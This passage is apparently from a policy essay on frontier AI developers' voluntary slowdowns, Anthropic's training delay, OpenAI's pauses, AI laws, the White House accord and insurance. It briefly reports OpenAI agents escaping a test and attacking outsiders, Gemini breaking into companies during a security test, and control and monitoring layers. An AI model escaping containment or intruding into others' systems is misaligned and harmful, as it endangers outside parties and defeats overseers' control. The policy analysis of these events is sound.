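- Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference.
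- It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Transferring more than 100 staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay, especially if they come from the teams that build the models. Anthropic can restart a training run in January, but engineers now working on security will not be improving the next model's abilities unless the company moves them back. Outsiders may have trouble telling whether the transfers last, because they are easier to reverse quietly than a public delay.

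UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei thinks today's models can't do this without people but may be able to soon.

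The wait delays research only slightly as long as people still do much of the work. If a new model makes Anthropic's research 20% faster than the previous one did, waiting two weeks to use it sets the company back just over two days. If a new model doubled the speed, the same wait would set it back a week. Keeping the rule will therefore be stronger evidence of Anthropic's commitment once models do most of the work.

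### How much six weeks slows the race

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also almost as long as the seven weeks a company typically spends in first place. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks and covered only one kind of training.

A pause of the same length now also means giving up more progress. METR evaluators who worked inside Anthropic estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate was highly uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

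But a company that delays one stage of training by six weeks loses less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers can spend the time finding better methods for the model that starts training in January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his research group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. The median forecast for the pretraining delay was only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

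The 14-day wait had a larger estimated effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. These estimates depend on many guesses about how AI will improve itself, and Lifland gives them wide ranges. The comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than the number of days, because delays add up when a rule applies to every new model.

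If Lifland's estimate is right and continuing research makes up for most of the lost time, the delay costs Anthropic less than the $1.6 billion in the earlier example, which assumed that a new model would reach customers a full six weeks late. That research also makes the delay less effective as a safety measure. A complete halt to capability research would do more to slow the danger but cost far more, and neither company has tried it for long.

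Supporters can answer that Anthropic delayed the run to improve protection and alignment for one model, not to postpone dangerous AI in general. Six weeks of work by an additional hundred people could achieve those improvements even if the rest of the industry kept its pace.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. If so, at least one rival took a lead in an important market while OpenAI was recovering from its pause and Anthropic was delaying its next run.

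However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dropped out of the leading group. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the model was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. GPT-6.2 Astra then put the company back at the frontier, although Mowshowitz found it less useful than its predecessor in many ways and kept mainly using Claude Opus 5.5.

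Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It is too early to see the training delay's effect on its revenue. A model that begins pretraining in January needs further training and testing before the company can sell it, so any loss will appear in 2027.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the gain was worth roughly $200 billion, about 30 times the $6.6 billion that a six-week delay could cost in the earlier example.

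The essay may have had little to do with it. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which obliged many funds to buy the shares. Careful investors already knew about the delay from the October prospectus, and Anthropic raised a record sum despite that disclosure.

### Restraint, or a reaction to incidents

The companies describe their decisions as restraint. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". The best evidence of restraint at Anthropic is that it delayed its next model nine months after dropping its promise to pause, when no rule required a delay and no incident had given it a specific problem to fix.

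Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, unlike the scientists who agreed on limits to genetic research in 1975. Its example is Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its incidents and stopped.

OpenAI's pauses fit the simpler explanation that companies stop when something goes wrong. Both its August and September pauses followed an escape by its own models. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) also links the August slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action, though a headline can't establish that the threat caused the slowdown. When Altman told staff in September that he wanted rivals to consider a joint pause, former researchers' warnings had just spread widely online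 and some employees had resigned.

Incidents alone don't produce a pause, though. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. A month later, Google began releasing the Gemini 4 series. Its incidents drew less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, which may explain why it didn't pause. If so, a developer's response depends on how closely the public is watching, as it did for the factories in the 33/50 program.

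A developer that has just learned that its safeguards don't work has good reason to stop and fix them. But a company that slows down only after an incident offers no protection against a first disaster that comes without warning.

### Fear of liability

Lawsuits could also make companies cautious. Under the ordinary American liability rules that Amodei wants to preserve, a company is responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. After July, OpenAI knew that its agents could escape from a test and attack outsiders. If it had changed nothing and this had happened again, a court would probably have found it negligent. A pause and a monitoring system would help the company defend itself.

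OpenAI's first measures fit this reasoning well because they focused on models that could reach other people's computers. Anthropic's delay fits it less well because nobody outside the company can sue over the alignment of a model that does not exist yet.

Amodei has also argued that complying with a new AI law should not be enough to shield companies from liability, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company driven mainly by fear of lawsuits would want that protection. No direct evidence, such as internal legal advice, shows that liability decided any of the pauses.

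### Commercial strategy

Critics say the calls for a slowdown serve the leading developers' commercial interests, because those developers would keep their lead if the government slowed everyone. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) attributes this argument to David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley. The investor Gavin Baker believed Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals would also help Anthropic in the long run.

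A company's pause does not stop anyone else's progress, so this argument explains the proposed laws better than the delays. A delay could still make the proposals more convincing. The essay appeared 11 days after the stock market listing, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings about danger have repeatedly come around the time of a product launch or fundraising round. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that some overlap is unavoidable. The prospectus shows that the company had chosen the delay before the listing.

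The pauses may also have cost less than they appear to. In September, OpenAI lacked the computing power to serve all its customers. Stopping some training could have freed processors for paying users, although it isn't known whether OpenAI used them that way. Anthropic's work on weight security also protects its own secrets. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to the later stages of training anyway.

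Another commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, suggests that the competition had eased because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and Chinese developers were falling behind now that American companies had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down with less risk of losing its position. In that case, q in the inequality was unusually low in November, and the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a closer race.

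Restraint can also help a developer recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Recruiting gains can therefore offset part of what a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure, which makes it hard to tell whether the developer acted from principle or self-interest. Mowshowitz cautions that applicants may praise such practices partly to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practices' value.

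### What would separate the explanations

Tech Trenches raises a more basic problem: nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders can't tell how firm the November date was. Anthropic also hasn't said that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which projects used a new model.

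Embedded evaluators could settle much of this by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with what happened afterwards, and finding out whether the reserved processors stood idle, ran safety research, served customers or trained something else. METR's visit to Anthropic ended on 29 October, just before the delay was due to begin, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A second visit would help only if METR could publish what it learned about the schedule.

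The companies' future conduct will also provide evidence, because the explanations lead to different expectations.

| If the main reason is | We would expect |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Delays without incidents, which last until the work is done even when a rival pulls ahead |
| Incidents and scrutiny | Pauses soon after public failures, and fewer of them as attention fades |
| Fear of liability | Strict limits on anything that could harm outsiders, and little delay for other safety work |
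| Commercial strategy | Pauses when computing is short or a training cycle has ended, with the processors going to profitable work |

OpenAI's record so far fits the second row best. Anthropic's is harder to place. Anthropic withheld Mythos when it had a lead to lose, and it delayed its next model even though no incident had prompted it to. Both decisions suggest restraint, but Anthropic also chose the length of each delay and judged for itself when the danger had passed.

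January will be informative if Anthropic's security or alignment work is behind schedule. The company would then have to choose between extending the delay and starting a training run that falls short of the standard it set in November, while under pressure from shareholders and from Google, which is releasing a model every few weeks. If it starts on time, outsiders will need some evidence that it met the standard, because the start date alone won't show whether it did or simply lost patience.

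## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

A developer that drops a voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation. A law can add a fine for breaking the commitment. It can also bind rivals to the same rule, so that keeping the commitment no longer puts the developer at a disadvantage. So far, American states have mostly relied on fines, and the fines are small.

### What the laws require

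California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

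SB 53 largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks. A developer must describe its capability thresholds and safeguards, but it can choose lenient ones. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had promised to pause could therefore legally withdraw the promise just before it had to keep it. Still, the duty to explain changes should make it harder for developers to loosen their frameworks quietly, as Stelling and colleagues found some had done.

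A company may also write a framework for the state that is separate from its broader safety policy. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If California can hold Anthropic only to the compliance framework, the more ambitious promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

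The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any "systemic risks" they pose, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

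Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a pause, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself, subject to the Commission's supervision.

| Duty | Where it applies | Main cost to the developer |
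|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and information about new models | California, New York | Staff |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York, EU | Staff and embarrassment |
| Test models, including by attacking them | EU | Staff, computing and some delay |
| Protect models from theft | EU | Security staff and slower research |
| Reduce systemic risks | EU | Anything from a filter to a long delay |
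| Restrict or withdraw a model if the Commission requires it | EU | Lost sales and possibly lost position |

Neither California nor New York requires a particular safeguard, such as a classifier against biological misuse. The EU requires developers to reduce the danger but mostly lets them choose how.

### Fines and the price of a delay

The six-week delay in the earlier example directly cost Anthropic $1.6 billion, or about $38 million a day. The table shows how long a delay would have the same direct cost as each law's largest fine. The EU figure is based on 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, assuming Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's.

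| Law | Largest fine | Delay with the same direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 40 minutes, then two hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 39 days |

Even the fines for 100 violations in California would cost Anthropic less than a three-day delay would. Fines this small could persuade a company to file a report on time, but not to hold back its best model.

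The European fine would be about $1.5 billion, nearly the direct cost of the six-week delay. But if the delay also raised the company's chance of losing its position by one percentage point, it would cost $6.6 billion, more than four times the fine. A company would also discount the fine by the chance of avoiding it. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably the greater threat. When the US government used export controls against Fable 5, Anthropic lost 19 days of sales.

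Breaking these laws can also have consequences beyond fines. A false statement about safety could help someone who sues the company, and an official finding that the company broke its own framework would be harder to dismiss than a blogger's criticism. These effects may matter more than the $1 million fine, although nobody has measured them.

### Why cheap measures become law first

Karnofsky says lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than something no company has tried. In his experience, they care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. He says the most promising AI laws largely require companies to have something like Anthropic's framework, and that none has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in specified circumstances.

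The history of the state laws supports him. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

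This doesn't show that lawmakers simply copied common practice. Developers and investors lobbied against the stricter bills, and they have the most reason to fight the rules that cost them the most. Companies may also have adopted safety frameworks partly because they expected regulation, which seems to be why some firms in the 33/50 program cut emissions. In that case, the law and the voluntary practice share a cause.

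The EU is a partial exception. Its duties to reduce risk and secure models could become expensive, and it adopted them in 2024, when few developers had published frameworks. But the code that spells out the duties is based heavily on those frameworks, including the idea that a company sets its own risk levels in advance.

If Karnofsky is right, a company that abandons a costly practice also makes that practice less likely to become law. Lawmakers can point to many published frameworks, but not to a company that has kept a binding promise to pause. Karnofsky answers that dropping the promise accurately signaled to regulators that companies can't keep the risks low without help from the law. That signal could persuade lawmakers to act, but it doesn't give them a working example to copy.

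### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

- Technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
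- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord asks for more on outside assessment than California's SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. But California can fine a company that breaks SB 53. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or a method of testing, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still claim to have kept its commitment.

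None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord mainly adds staff costs, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators more access than it provides for. It may change xAI's behavior more, since xAI received a failing grade for safety in the summer.

The accord could also become the basis for a law. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), its signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Karnofsky describes this route, in which companies adopt an affordable practice and lawmakers then require it of everyone.

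### Amodei's five principles

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws. According to The Decoder, in June 2026, after Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, the company proposed compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

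In the essay of 30 November that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. Frontier companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
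3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as large banks admit supervisors.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

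The first three extend practices that some developers have already begun, so they should be the easiest to pass. Mowshowitz doubts that they would achieve much by themselves, because a company could probably satisfy a risk report requirement without taking it seriously. The power to block a model would make the tests matter.

The fourth principle would set a company back much more than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. Calculated the same way, the loss would be 10 to 15 days of progress if the new model made research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubled the speed. If only one company accepted the principle, it would fall behind its competitors with every new model.

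A law would remove most of that disadvantage. If every rival had to accept the same six-week delay, most of the $5 billion for lost position in the earlier example would disappear, leaving the direct cost of $1.6 billion. The direct cost might also fall, because customers could not switch to a rival's newer model during the delay.

But developers outside the United States would not have to wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed a model by 30 to 45 days and Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-month lead would last only four to six generations of models. Amodei therefore wants to combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centers.

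He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, Lotz reports. Otherwise, companies could accept a weak federal law to escape stronger state ones.

### Altman and Brockman's shared standards

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve. They would apply it even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might not be able to control something they can't understand. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

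They argue for common rules because caution should not put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. As in the race models, a firm that expects its rivals to race may race too.

To make progress visible, OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor measure of abilities that a model gains later, through reinforcement learning on tasks such as hacking. OpenAI accepts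 that a shared standard would need other tests as well.

OpenAI doesn't explain who would enforce its limits, but an industry body could. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes giving the Frontier Model Forum a role similar to that of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokerage firms have to join. The Authority writes rules for its members, subject to approval by a government agency, and can fine, suspend or expel those who break them. Because Congress would authorize the arrangement, developers could agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

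Minor rules could take effect at once, helping the regulator keep up with new models. But Thomas goes too far in claiming that competition left Anthropic "no choice" but to abandon its old commitment, because nine months later the company delayed its next model even though no such regulator existed.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. UA.News reports that David Sacks accused the company in 2025 of "regulatory capture", an industry's control of its own regulation. The accusation became more persuasive in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. After the November essay, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that rules written for companies that can afford large legal teams would keep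 everyone else out. He also objected that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who could stop a model.

Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so complying with safety rules would add little to the barrier to newcomers. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most startups. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and most are wary of the industry.

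These replies address the cost of compliance better than they address control over the rules. An established company could lobby for thresholds that its own models pass or for tests that suit its methods. Thomas's proposal is particularly vulnerable to this kind of influence because every member would have a seat on the governing board. He would, however, add independent directors and public comment.

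A waiting period, by contrast, should help rivals catch up. It would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so the leader would usually face it first. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unwise to ask for one, unless it expected to lose that lead soon.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Their bill would remove developers' incentive to race, but it would need a definition of superintelligence that courts could apply.

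### What insurance could add

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to be careful without a regulator having to choose each safeguard. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover reckless ones. Liability alone gives a company too little reason to be careful because the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $1.3 trillion would expect to lose at most $1.3 billion.

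Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance could reduce harm in frontier AI, but only if governments require it and design the requirement carefully. Insured companies may take less care because someone else pays for accidents, so the insurer has to monitor them closely enough to make up for that. Trout wants a specialized insurer to cover a few large developers against catastrophes, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. He prefers a mutual, which its customers own jointly, because each developer would lose money if another had an accident and would therefore have a reason to insist that all of them be careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

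The main difficulty is the size of the risk. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. With the same 0.1% chance of disaster, a policy of that size would cost about $500,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. A reckless developer charged ten times as much would save about $4.5 million a year by becoming careful, less than Anthropic would lose by delaying a model for three hours. Insurance on this scale could change developers' behavior only through the inspections and conditions that come with it.
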